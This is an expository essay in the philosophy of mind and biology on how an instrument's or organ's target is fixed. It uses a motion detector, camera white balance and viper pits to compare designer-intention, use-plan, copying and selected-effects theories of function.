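# Designed and natural targets: what fixes an instrument's purpose, and whether artefacts can be about anything in their own right

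## What is an instrument's target, and why does it need one?

An instrument's target is what it is supposed to report on, such as temperature for a thermometer or the time for a clock. Philosophers of mind care about targets because perceptions and beliefs also seem to have them, and an account of where targets come from might help explain how a physical state can be about anything. A passive infrared motion detector, the kind that switches on a porch light or sets off a burglar alarm, is a convenient first example because it is simple and its owners often complain of false alarms.

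All warm things give off infrared radiation, and a person's skin gives off noticeably more than a wall at room temperature. The detector sends out no beam. A lens with many small facets divides the room into zones, and the circuit behind it compares the infrared arriving from neighbouring zones. When a warm body crosses from one zone into the next, the circuit signals an alarm if the balance shifts enough. Some models need a difference of only one degree Celsius between the intruder and the background, according to Bowen, Sohinki and Potter (2017) in *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a technical guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The detector responds to changes in infrared, not to the amount. *Building-in-Briefcase*, a paper on a portable kit of sensors for buildings, describes a module that gives no signal when the whole room warms up evenly or when a person in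 the room keeps still.

An invented one-month log for a detector in the hallway of a house shows 100 alarms. Residents set off 70, the cat 18, warm air from a heater 10, and intruders 2. Another intruder crossed the hall under a heat-blocking blanket, whose outer surface was about as warm as the walls, and set off no alarm. The causes are ordinary. Bowen and colleagues list space heaters, ventilation outlets and small animals among the sources of unwanted alarms, and warn that an intruder may get past when the room is close to body temperature.

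How many mistakes did the detector make? That depends on what it was supposed to report.

| Target | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change in infrared | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A warm moving body | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| A person | 72 | 28 | 1 |
| An intruder | 2 | 98 | 1 |

If the target is a change in infrared, the heater's warm air produces correct alarms, and even the intruder under the blanket is no miss, since no change worth the name reached the sensor. If the target is a warm moving body, the ten heater alarms become false and the blanket becomes a failure. The weight of that one miss varies too: it is one warm body in 91, one person in 73, or one intruder in 3. Somebody who wanted a hallway light could live with this month. Somebody who wanted a burglar alarm would send the thing back. (Both are common uses of such sensors, as *Synthetic Generation of Passive Infrared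 Motion Sensor Data Using a Game Engine* notes.)

The physical events are the same on all four rows. A complete record of the circuit's voltages or a film of the hallway would not help to choose between the rows, because each would look the same whichever row is right. So something besides the month's events has to determine which alarms were mistakes. It might be what the manufacturer had in mind, what the owner bought the box for, or, in the case of a sense organ, some fact about ancestry.

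People who install alarms have had to build this into their vocabulary. Prell (1978), in *Interior Intrusion Alarm Systems*, defines a nuisance alarm as one in which the system detects a change that it "was designed to detect" but that poses no security threat. The cat's 18 alarms fit this well. They are correct as outputs of the detector but wrong as outputs of the security system, so Prell's definition in effect uses two targets. Prell keeps "false alarm" for an alarm with no apparent cause. Infrared was the same nearly forty years later, but Bowen and colleagues keep the term for nuisance alarms that the equipment itself generates, for example through a failed component.

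### Being about something

Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives two examples, a belief that spring is coming and a desire for chocolate. The word has no special connection with intending to do things. Franz Brentano reintroduced it to philosophy in 1874 to describe the directedness of mental states in general.

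A state's content is what the state represents as being so, and therefore the condition under which it is correct. The belief that today is sunny is true only on sunny days; the belief that today is hot has a different content, so it is true on a different set of days. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, distinguishes a state's target from its content. The two are easy to confuse in the case of a burglar alarm, because an alarm whose target is intruders is correct exactly when there is an intruder.

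A state misrepresents when it represents something as so that is not so. Many philosophers think that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent at all. It is hard to see why anyone should call a state the belief that the day is sunny if it could not be false on a cloudy day.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has one particular content rather than another. The table above concerns only the second question. It doesn't address whether an alarm ringing in an empty hallway is about anything, and we can count a motion detector's errors without settling that.

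### Why indication leaves no room for error

An obvious proposal is that physics supplies the target, so that an alarm is about whatever it indicates. One state indicates another when it is reliably linked to it and so carries information about it. Smoke indicates fire in this way, and nobody had to decide that it should.

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who built his theory of content on this idea, gave indication a strict definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. An event of type R indicates that a condition C holds if and only if

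- C does in fact hold, and
- the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background conditions are in place (for the detector, a charged battery and a clean lens, say).

By definition, something can indicate C only if C holds, so it cannot indicate C wrongly. If there is no fire, the smoke just fails to indicate one. Indication differs in this way from representation, since misrepresentation is common.

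If we treat the frequencies in the hallway log as probabilities, then given an alarm, the probability of a change in infrared is 1, of a warm moving body 0.9, of a person 0.72, and of an intruder 0.02. Under the strict definition, the alarm therefore indicates only a change in infrared. Even the two alarms that intruders set off do not indicate an intruder. We needed to explain the detector's mistakes, but the strict definition selects the one target on which the detector made none.

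A looser standard of reliability does not settle what the alarm is supposed to report, because lowering the threshold adds candidates without ruling any out. If a link counts as reliable when it holds nine times in ten, the alarm indicates warm moving bodies as well as changes in infrared, and alarms set off by heaters start to look like exceptions. At seven times in ten, it also indicates people. Intruders, which are what the buyer of a burglar alarm cares about, would qualify only at a much lower threshold. Most alarms for rare dangers are probably also set off mainly by other things.

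Causal theories have the same problem. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes states of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Joan, who sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. On this theory, because a fox caused the belief, it means something like "there is a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. Every would-be error becomes a correct report because its cause is included in its content. Jerry Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, because each new kind of cause adds another "or" to the content. The hallway alarm would end up meaning "resident or cat or warm air or intruder". A theory of content needs a principled way to exclude some causes. To adapt a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but nobody wants to conclude that the thought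 is about blows to the head.

Dretske's later answer was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Things don't always perform their functions, so on this account a state can be wrong. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* gives the example of a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark. Its content is "it's dark", even when the state occurs at noon.

This relies heavily on the word "supposed". Philosophers who explain content by functions use it to mean that a thing has a function, which it may fail to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, a gland in the brain, which may have the function of secreting melatonin even though it can no longer secrete any. On this view, that the gland is malfunctioning is a fact about it, like its size, and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

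### Designed and natural targets

A doorbell is there to tell people that someone is pressing the button, so when a fault makes it ring with nobody at the door, people count the ring as a mistake. Feser (2010), discussing Dretske's doorbell in a blog post, observes that this function derives from our purposes, and that Dretske hoped to find natural functions that do not. A designed target is one that an instrument has because a maker or user gave it that purpose, while a natural target is one that a system has without anyone having assigned it. Sense organs are the obvious place to look for natural targets. On the usual scientific account nobody designed the eye, yet it seems that an eye can get a scene wrong rather than merely respond to light.

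The literature mostly uses the terms conventional and natural functions, and derived and original intentionality. "Designed target" and "natural target" are not standard terms, but they are convenient labels for discussing both distinctions at once. They do not match the division between artefacts and organisms, because an organism can have a designed target. Coal miners used to take canaries underground to warn them of poisonous gas, so a bird that collapsed from an unrelated illness gave a false alarm.

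If there are natural targets, something has to fix them. Pit vipers, for example, have natural infrared detectors, a pair of heat-sensitive pits on the head.

One proposal is that the target is whatever the mechanism responds to. The target of the pits is then a contrast in warmth, which researchers can measure in a laboratory without knowing anything about how snakes live. But as in the top row of the table, whatever sets the organ off is then what it was supposed to indicate, so the organ is never wrong. A defender can try to count only the responses that occur in good conditions, but must then explain which conditions are good.

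Another proposal is that the target depends on what the organ was selected for. If the pits spread among ancestral vipers because they led those snakes to prey, the target is prey, or something close to it. A strike at a sun-warmed stone is then an error, even though the pits responded to the stone exactly as they respond to a mouse. Most philosophers who explain content in terms of functions favour some version of this proposal.

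The remaining candidate is what the organ now contributes to keeping the system going. The pits help keep this snake fed and alive, whatever happened to its ancestors. In a wild viper, present contribution and selection history will usually give the same answer. They can differ when a way of life changes. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from forelimbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, but they now contribute to swimming. Damage is a problem for the present-contribution view, because a ruined pit contributes nothing, and a theory based only on what a part does now needs some further reason to call the pit broken rather than a part with no job.

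The choice matters beyond vipers because of the distinction between derived and original intentionality. Derived intentionality comes from minds giving something a meaning or a use, as with a road sign. Original intentionality does not come from the intentionality of anything else. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* argues that some intentionality must be original, because otherwise there is a regress. If one state has its meaning because people use their thoughts to interpret it, and those thoughts have theirs because of further thoughts, and so on, the meaning is never explained.

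A designed target cannot stop that regress, because it presupposes someone with a purpose, and having a purpose is already a way of being directed at something. If the hallway alarm is about intruders only because its owner wants to know about intruders, its intentionality is derived, and we still have to explain how the owner's desire can be about intruders. A natural target might explain this, but only if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states, the functions used in the explanation do not themselves depend on other intentional states. Many philosophers expect consciousness to provide the explanation instead. Even those who rely on functions have to add something to them, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but is not about blood or anything else.

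## What fixes the target of a camera or a motion detector?

With artefacts it is tempting to answer that somebody decided. But a burglar alarm passes through many hands. An engineer designs it, a firm goes on making it because it sells, an installer explains how to use it, and a householder switches it on at night. These people nearly always agree about what the alarm is for, which makes it hard to tell whose view counts. It is more useful to look at cases in which they disagree, or in which the device lets everyone down. Here are three, all invented:

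- A zoologist straps a burglar alarm to a tree and uses it to count deer.
- A unit leaves the factory with a cracked sensor and never gives a single signal.
- A hallway alarm turns out to keep an excellent record of how badly an elderly resident sleeps, because she walks to the kitchen whenever she is awake. Nobody intended this and nobody has noticed it.

Most people would probably agree that the deer is no false alarm for the zoologist, that the dead unit is broken, and that the record of bad nights is so far just an accident. Five candidates for what fixes the target give these verdicts:

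| What fixes the target | A deer sets off the alarm | The unit never worked | The alarm tracks bad nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | False alarm | Broken | Accident |
| The plan of use passed to users | Correct, if the zoologist has a sound plan | Broken | Accident |
| The present user's purpose | Correct | Broken, so long as the owner wants an alarm | Accident |
| The history of copying a successful model | False alarm | Broken | Accident, unless it has kept the model in production |
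| What the mechanism responds to | Correct | Not broken | On a par with everything else it tracks |

The plan of use comes out best, although the table flatters it a little.

### Designers, users and copies

The designer's intention explains why a device that fails counts as broken. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a family of accounts on which an artefact is what its original author intended it to be, where "author" covers inventors and builders as well as designers. Somebody meant the dead unit to detect intruders, and it doesn't, so it is broken. On this view, even the first device of its kind can be broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* quotes the philosopher Karen Neander, for whom it is enough that the designer "believes or hopes" that the thing will have the desired effect and selects it for that purpose. But the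 designer's intention gives an implausible result for the detector on the tree. Every deer would set off a false alarm, and an alarm would be correct only if an intruder, such as a poacher, set it off.

If the user's purpose overrides the designer's, the zoologist's deer can be correct detections, but it becomes hard to say when a device is malfunctioning. Neander allows that a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function on the spot. Suppose, then, that the householder finds out that her unit is dead and leaves it on the wall to scare burglars. It does that perfectly well, so if only her present purpose counts, it is no longer broken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory with intentions as its only source of functions has trouble separating what a thing is for from what someone happens to be doing with it. Manufacturers make this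 distinction in practice. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, mentions that many warranties cover only damage from proper use, so they would probably not cover a zoologist whose burglar alarm misses half the deer.

An artefact's history of being copied supplies a standard that stays the same when people's purposes change. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that an artefact's proper function is normally the effect that led people to reproduce earlier things of its kind. If this model stayed in production because it caught burglars, each unit is supposed to catch burglars, even if its sensor is cracked. By that standard, the deer are still false alarms. Beth Preston accepts this part of Millikan's account but adds a second kind of function for such cases, which depends on what a thing now contributes to a larger system. For example, potters keep making plates because plates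 hold food, but a plate under a flowerpot functions well as a saucer.

Copying could also turn an unnoticed effect into a target while excluding most other effects. Artiga's example is a totem pole, which may strengthen a group's identity though nobody in the tribe intends that. If this effect helps to explain why people keep carving totem poles, a copying theory can count it as a function. The record of bad nights would need a similar history to count as a target. For example, households with this alarm might look after their elderly relatives better, giving the model a good reputation that makes it sell, even though no buyer knows how it earned that reputation.

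The theory has more trouble with new inventions. The first motion detector was not copied from earlier ones, so it had no history to give it a function. If it also failed to work, its performance could not give it one either, yet its inventor surely thought it was failing at something. Millikan deals with this by bringing intentions back in. An intention's function is to produce something that achieves its goal, so a device that someone builds to open cans is supposed to open cans, however badly it does so.

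Some artefacts, such as the fertility talismans mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have a long history of being copied but have never worked. A similar instrument would be a box that a firm sells as a bomb detector, with nothing inside that responds to explosives. The firm may make thousands, but not because any of them ever found a bomb. Yet people would call the box a fraud because it is supposed to detect bombs and can't. This is also a problem for the view that the designer's intention fixes the target, since the fraudster never meant the box to find anything.

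We cannot identify a target for the box or the dead unit from what its mechanism responds to, because neither responds to anything relevant, so by that standard neither has anything to get wrong. Lynne Rudder Baker argues in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that the concepts of artefact, function and malfunction make sense only together. She compares them to being in debt, which is not a mental state but would be impossible in a world without minds. If she is right, examining the dead unit could show that no current flows through the sensor, but not, by itself, that the unit is broken.

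### Plans of use

In 2006 the philosophers Kroes and Meijers introduced a set of papers on the "dual nature" of technical artefacts. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011) summarises the idea before criticising it. On this view, an artefact is a physical structure, subject to the same laws as a stone, and also has a function, which refers to what people want. A description that leaves out either is incomplete. This is hard to dispute, but it does not explain how the two natures connect or whose wants matter.

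Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, connect them through what they call a use plan, a series of considered actions by which someone pursues a goal with the help of objects. Putting water in the pot, filling the filter and so on is a use plan for the percolator and for the coffee grounds. Designing is mainly a matter of working out such a plan and passing it on, and describing a new object is an optional extra. Functions then depend on plans. An agent is justified in ascribing a capacity to an item as its function, relative to a use plan and a supporting account, if and only if

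- the agent believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan achieves its goals partly because of it;
- the agent can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account; and
- the agent has communicated the plan and these beliefs to other people, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds the beliefs.

This handles the bomb detector case well. The buyer has a plan for using the box and the seller's false testimony about it, so the buyer may be justified in thinking that it is for finding bombs, even though the seller doesn't think so.

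A plan for using a device can also make up for the limits of its circuit. A motion detector can't distinguish a burglar from a resident, but if the householder follows an instruction to switch the alarm on only when the house is empty, nearly everyone who sets it off will be an intruder. In the hallway log, following that instruction would have prevented the 70 alarms that residents set off.

The zoologist believes that the detector responds to deer, she can justify the belief, and her plan is a good one. Read strictly, though, the definition also requires her to have told somebody, and it seems odd that the correctness of her deer count should depend on that. The dead unit raises a similar worry. An owner who knows that its sensor is cracked no longer believes that it can detect anything, and so fails the definition's first condition. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction without relying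 on functions. On their account, proper use follows a plan that society has institutionalised, and effective use follows a plan that it is rational to expect to work. Roughly, malfunction is possible because proper use is not always effective.

On this approach, a thing's purpose is relative to a plan. Houkes and Vermaas give the example of aspirin, which is a painkiller when someone takes an occasional high dose for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes a low dose every day. They limit this relativity by appealing to proper use (a screwdriver that sometimes opens a paint can is still a screwdriver) and accept the relativity that remains. This seems right for instruments. The manufacturer can call the deer a false alarm and the zoologist can call it a correct detection without disagreeing about any fact, so long as each makes clear which job they mean.

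Vaesen objects that the dual nature programme treats everything people want from an artefact as part of its function. In the 1920s, a Dr Geyser used an X-ray device called the Tricho System to remove unwanted facial hair. The device performed its function, but it also gave people skin cancer. An instrument's target likewise covers only part of what people want from it. An alarm's target, for example, does not determine how many errors the owner should tolerate, or whether the alarm should use a siren loud enough to deafen the neighbours.

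Preston, more basically, rejects the idea that a designer's intention is sufficient for a function. In *Doing Things with Things* she points out that designers, makers and users constantly consult one another, so an intentionalist needs an account of collective intentions, but she sets this problem aside. Her main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that intentions have a history too. People intend to put a plate under a flowerpot only where plates and potted plants already exist. Purposes and proper functions arise from the same process of use and reproduction, so it is a mistake to treat the designer's purpose as the source of the function.

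This is plausible as an account of where designers get their ideas, but it less clearly shows that designers can't give a thing a function. A judge's authority also comes from a long history, and her verdict still settles the case. The prototype that never worked is the stronger reply, because only the designer's intention seems able to give it a function. Vermaas and Houkes once set four requirements for a theory of artefact function and argued that only a theory based on intentions, not reproduction, could meet them all. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that intention-based theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement, so neither kind of theory meets all four. According to Artiga, she is prepared to give up functions that nothing has ever performed, although she finds them intuitively appealing.

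Artiga combines the two. An effect is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if people have reproduced that type of artefact partly because it had the effect, and some agent in control designs, makes or uses this particular one for that effect. A working alarm in a hallway meets both conditions. The zoologist's alarm meets only the second, so counting deer is presumably a marginal function. That seems about right, since she can judge the alarm's errors by whether it counts deer correctly, but she couldn't claim a refund if it miscounted them.

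### Dretske's three kinds of representational system

Dretske explains representation by the function of indicating. He was less concerned with whose purpose counts than with what a purpose can make use of. He divided representational systems into three types, which Scaruffi summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*.

Type I systems consist of symbols with no power of their own to indicate anything, such as codes. If a football coach uses a pepper pot to stand for the goalkeeper, the pot goes wherever the coach puts it, so if it ends up in the wrong place, the mistake is the coach's. Type II systems, which include gauges, use signs that are causally connected to what they indicate, but people give them the job of indicating it. In Type III, the natural systems, the function does not come from makers or users. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*,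 illustrates this with a cat called Zoey. Some state inside her reliably accompanies the sound of food falling into her dish. Because investigating the dish brought her food when she was a kitten, that state now makes her come running, and on Dretske's view this is how it acquired the function of indicating the sound. If someone pours marbles and she comes running, the state has misrepresented.

A thermometer belongs with the gauges. Its mercury rises with the temperature whether or not anyone is looking, but people can use it to measure other things. Nineteenth-century explorers used thermometers to measure altitude, since water boils at a lower temperature higher up a mountain. Low-pressure weather also lowers the boiling point, so the same reading can give the correct water temperature but the wrong altitude.

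Speedometers are similar. A speedometer that works from the rotation of the wheels indicates how fast they are turning and, with standard tyres, how fast the car is going. If the car has tyres with a circumference 5 per cent larger, it is doing 105 kilometres an hour when the speedometer shows 100. This is an error only because the speedometer is supposed to indicate the speed of the car.

Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, claims that a fuel gauge's construction and the laws governing it make clear what the gauge indicates. Perhaps they do, but they don't show which of those things it is meant to indicate. If someone fills the tank with water, a float gauge gives the correct level of liquid but the wrong level of petrol. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains that a thermostat's designer determines what it is meant to indicate. Stich's doubts are about animals,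 which have no designer.

A camera is also a Type II system, since its sensor responds to light by nature and reports on scenes because people want pictures. But photographs call for a further distinction, which Dretske draws between topic and comment. The topic of a photograph is whatever the photographer took it of, and the comment is how the picture represents that thing. A distant, blurred photograph of a black horse is still a picture of a black horse, but it shows only a spot. Whether the camera has made a mistake depends on what kind of comment it is supposed to make. (It need not be making one at all. Dretske imagines using the picture to cover a hole in the wall, where a picture of a white cow would do as well. Reuse of that kind gives a thing a purpose but no target.)

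### Why a camera might turn a brick wall grey

Colour is one comment that a camera can get wrong. A sheet of white paper reflects proportionally more red light under an incandescent bulb than at noon. People see it as white in both conditions, and most photographers want it white in the picture. The camera records three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, and has to correct them without a record of the light source. One simple method, grey-world white balance, assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. If the recorded average isn't grey, the method treats the difference as an effect of the light and rescales the numbers to remove it.

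Suppose that in a photograph of a living room the channels average 150 for red, 120 for green and 90 for blue. The camera takes green as its reference and calculates a gain for each channel:

- red: 120 / 150 = 0.8
- green: 120 / 120 = 1.0
- blue: 120 / 90 = 1.33

The camera multiplies every value by the gain for its channel, so that all three channels average 120. A sheet of white paper with recorded values of 200, 160 and 120 comes out at 160 in each channel, which is neutral. If the things in the room do average out to grey, the camera has undone the effect of the lamp.

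Now someone photographs a brick wall at noon, in neutral light. Bricks are reddish, so the averages might again be 150, 120 and 90. The camera applies the same gains, which turn the wall's average colour grey. An unusually red brick, at 170, 115 and 80, comes out at 136, 115 and 107, which is only slightly red. A small white sign, at 160 in each channel, comes out at 128, 160 and 213, which is distinctly blue.

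If the camera's target is the colour of surfaces, the picture of the wall is wrong. If the target is balanced channels, the picture is right, because the channels balance exactly. If the target is the light that reached the lens, the picture of the wall is wrong and so is the picture of the living room, because the correction discarded accurate information about a yellowish lamp. Someone photographing a sunset may want to keep the colour of the light, and will choose a different setting.

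In a sense, the gains have a purpose built into them, since nobody multiplies blue by 1.33 for its own sake. An engineer who found this routine in an unfamiliar camera could work out that it equalises the channels, and would guess with some confidence that the designers wanted to cancel the colour of the light. But her guess would rely on what people usually want from photographs. The arithmetic is the same in the living room and at the wall, and nothing in it makes one result a success and the other a failure.

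### How far construction narrows the target

Construction limits what a device can get right. A motion detector can't tell a burglar carrying a crowbar from one carrying an umbrella, and neither its label nor its owner's wishes can change that. Construction doesn't strictly limit which targets a device can have, since the bomb detector's target is bombs even though it can find them only by luck. But people seldom knowingly keep an instrument that does no better than guessing, so in practice construction rules out most possible targets.

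An instrument's purpose can further narrow down its possible targets. Suppose a manufacturer masks part of an alarm's lens so that a cat on the floor no longer sets it off. The mask would make sense if the target is a person, but would be strange if the target were any warm moving body. No mask will separate burglars from residents, though, and for that the alarm depends on someone who knows when the house should be empty. The target fixed by purpose has to be among the things the device does track, such as the liquid level and the amount of petrol for a fuel gauge, or the balance of the channels and the colour of the bricks for a camera.

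Better engineering does not remove the choice of target, even if a sufficiently good camera would respond to surface colour and little else. Engineers who replace the grey-world routine with one that copes with brick walls think of the new camera as doing the same job better. If the mechanism fixed the target, the old camera would already have been doing its own job perfectly, and the new one would be doing a different job.

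## How can a part of an organism be for something that nobody designed?

Nobody designed a viper's pits or chose them for a purpose, so no designer or user settles their target. But young vipers grow pits because their parents had them, and on one of the theories about artefacts, a history of copying is enough to give a thing a function. The selected-effects theory of function, also called the etiological theory, applies this idea to organisms. Roughly, a part is for whatever earlier parts of its type did that explains why such parts still exist.

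### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that takes up two lines. X has the function Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Wright wanted to separate functions from lucky accidents. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) gives the example of his nose, which helps him breathe and also holds up his glasses. Only the breathing helps explain why people have noses.

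Read literally, the first line is puzzling. A nose forms in the womb, before its owner has taken a breath, so it is unclear how breathing could explain why it is there. The formula also lets in things that aren't for anything. Christopher Boorse gave the best-known example in *Wright on functions* (1976). A hose carrying poisonous gas springs a leak, and the gas knocks out a scientist before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it does, since otherwise he would have repaired it. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is the leak's function. But nobody thinks that the leak is for anything, or that it would be malfunctioning if dirt blocked it.

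Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts Boorse's examples, using a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. Without the weight on top, the small rock would wash away, so it too is there because of what it does. He credits Ruth Millikan with the answer to these counterexamples. On her account, functions belong to things that come in lineages of copies, and selection has to be part of the explanation of why the present copies exist. The leak is a single leak that happens to have disabled the person who would have mended it, not a copy of earlier leaks that did better than their rivals by releasing gas.

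This repair also solves the puzzle about the nose. A baby has a nose because its ancestors breathed through theirs, so no effect has to come before its cause.

### What a viper's pits are for

Karen Neander published what is probably the most influential version of the theory for organs in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. She defines an organ's proper function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

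An invented history of the pits illustrates this. Suppose that one in a hundred of the ancestral snakes had two shallow hollows on its head, slightly more sensitive to warmth than the skin around them, and the rest had smooth heads. The hollows helped a snake to strike accurately at mice in the dark, but they also collected grit and made the head a tiny bit lighter. Thanks to the extra mice, snakes with hollows left 5 per cent more offspring. Assume, for simplicity, that each young snake takes after a single parent. The ratio of hollowed to smooth snakes starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation, so it reaches 99 to 1 after about 190 generations.

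Nearly all the later snakes have hollows because hollows helped their ancestors catch mice. If the hollows had collected just as much grit but hadn't helped snakes catch more mice, they would have stayed rare. So the pits of living vipers, which descend from those hollows, are for locating prey, and collecting grit is a side effect. The theory allows an organ to have more than one function. If the hollows had spread partly because they also led snakes to cool shelter, the pits would be for finding shelter too.

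A claim about function is therefore a claim about the past, and it can be false. Zoologists have proposed that zebras' stripes are for keeping off biting flies, which seem to dislike landing on striped surfaces. If stripes spread for some other reason, then on this theory the zoologists are wrong about the function, even if the stripes do keep flies off. Garson says that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but he doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them. To explain that, we need the zebra's genes and development. A trait also doesn't have to be common to have a function. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and Garson thinks that their unusual features have functions too.

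A trait can be useful without having a function. Godfrey-Smith discusses fruit flies, which develop faster in the heat and end up smaller. Large flies survive dry air better. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, so the flies grow large in the cooler, drier places where size helps them. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the flies there are small where they would benefit from being large. Philip Kitcher has a broader account of function. As Godfrey-Smith reads it, this account implies that the Middle Eastern flies' metabolism has the function of adjusting their size to the climate. Godfrey-Smith denies this, because heat affects size as an inevitable result of how the flies' bodies work, not because the effect was helpful. He seems right, since the Puerto Rican flies have much the same chemistry, and it is hard to see how a difference in the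 weather could give an enzyme a purpose.

William Harvey worked out what the heart is for in the early seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so he can't have meant anything about selection when he said what it was for. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, replies that her definition of function is something closer to a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H2O, and not an account of what people have in mind. On this view, Harvey could be right about what hearts are for without knowing what made him right. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, thinks it a mistake to rest the defence of such a definition on this reply, because the analysis of concepts has an important role in the philosophy of science.

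### Broken parts and what "supposed to" means

The selected-effects theory explains how a damaged pineal gland can still have the function of secreting melatonin. The gland has that function because of what earlier glands did, so an injury can destroy its ability to secrete melatonin without removing the function. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which is also a matter of history.

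Damaged parts are the basis of one of Millikan's main arguments for bringing in history, since she thinks that theories without it handle them badly, though defenders of those theories have replies. Her own theory still has to count a ruined pit as a pit. If only organs that respond to warmth were pits, a ruined one would not be a pit and would have no function that it was failing to perform. Membership of the type therefore has to depend on descent, much as a burglar alarm with a cracked sensor still belongs to its model.

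A part can also fail without being broken. A snake's healthy heat-sensing pit may respond to a sun-warmed stone, and then it has failed to locate prey. An account of targets must cover both kinds of failure, since a motion detector can go wrong either because its sensor is cracked or because a cat sets it off.

Philosophers often call functions "normative", which is a little misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to talk of statistical norms, which is purely descriptive. Garson mentions the idea that male jealousy has the function of making men wary of unfaithful partners. If that is true, a man who never feels jealous might have a mechanism that isn't performing its function, but it wouldn't follow that he ought to be jealous or that he needs treatment.

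Some traits spread in ways that make biologists reluctant to say they have a function. Buller describes a gene, the segregation distorter, that damages sperm carrying the rival version of the gene. In a male with one copy, 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm carry the distorter. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. The gene survives because it disrupts sperm production, so a simple selected-effects formula counts that disruption as its function, but biologists don't. Neander's wording seems to avoid the problem, because it requires the effect to have helped the organism's ancestors, and this gene spreads at its carriers' expense.

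### When the old job disappears

Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of an emu's ancestors for flight. If any past selection could fix a function, every emu's wings would still be for flight and would be malfunctioning. Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the theory, on which only recent selection counts. Godfrey-Smith takes a trait's function to be the effect for which selection has recently maintained it. This fits a distinction biologists already draw between how a trait first became established and what it is for. On this view, a penguin's flippers are for swimming, if selection has recently maintained them for that, and an emu's wings are no longer for flight.

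Selection can go on maintaining a trait after every member of the species has it, by removing harmful new mutations. But if no such mutations arise for a while, selection has nothing to remove, and the trait would seem to lose its function merely by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schwartz's proposal that a trait keeps its function through such a period as long as it is still useful.

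The theory doesn't say exactly how recent the selection must be. Suppose a storm strands some pit vipers on an island without mammals or birds, where they live on lizards as cool as the rocks. Snakes born with defective pits now do as well as the others, and over many generations the pits decay. A pit that can't detect warmth is broken at first, but much later it is just a hollow. For some generations in between, there may be no fact about whether such a pit is failing at anything. That seems tolerable, since the change is gradual.

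### Selection within a lifetime

Evolution can't directly explain how Zoey the cat came to have a state whose function is to indicate the sound of food in her dish. Many selected-effects theorists reply that natural selection is only one kind of selection. In trial-and-error learning, an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever. Pulling the lever brings a food pellet, so the animal does it more often. It pulls the lever now because doing so brought food before, which gives the behaviour a function that may have no precedent in evolution. Similarly, the immune system produces antibodies of a great many shapes, and those that fit an invader multiply.

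Millikan extends the theory to culture. Suppose a recipe for cooking a root happens to remove a poison. The families who use it stay healthy, and their neighbours copy them without knowing why it works. Removing the poison is then the recipe's function, although no cook intended it.

Learning is a problem for the answer to Boorse, however. Godfrey-Smith points out that an inner state recruited by learning, as in Dretske's theory, hardly belongs to a lineage of copies. Requiring a lineage would therefore deny these states a function, but dropping the requirement would make the rock in the stream a counterexample again.

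Garson's solution is to drop copying but keep selection. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than their rivals. (Whether the training of machines counts as selection of either kind is a separate dispute.)

Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. Most neurons in the relevant layer of a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters cover one eye from birth, within a few months most of these neurons respond only to the open eye, and this doesn't change when the cover comes off. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered keep neurons that respond to both. The experimenters inferred that connections from the two eyes compete, and that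 the active ones drive out the others. These connections, or synapses, don't have offspring, but the ones that remain are there because they carried visual information, so on his theory carrying it is their function.

He argues that people accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. In his view, retention without copying does all of this too, so there is no principled reason to insist on copying. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends the traditional requirement that only things that are in some sense reproductions can have functions.

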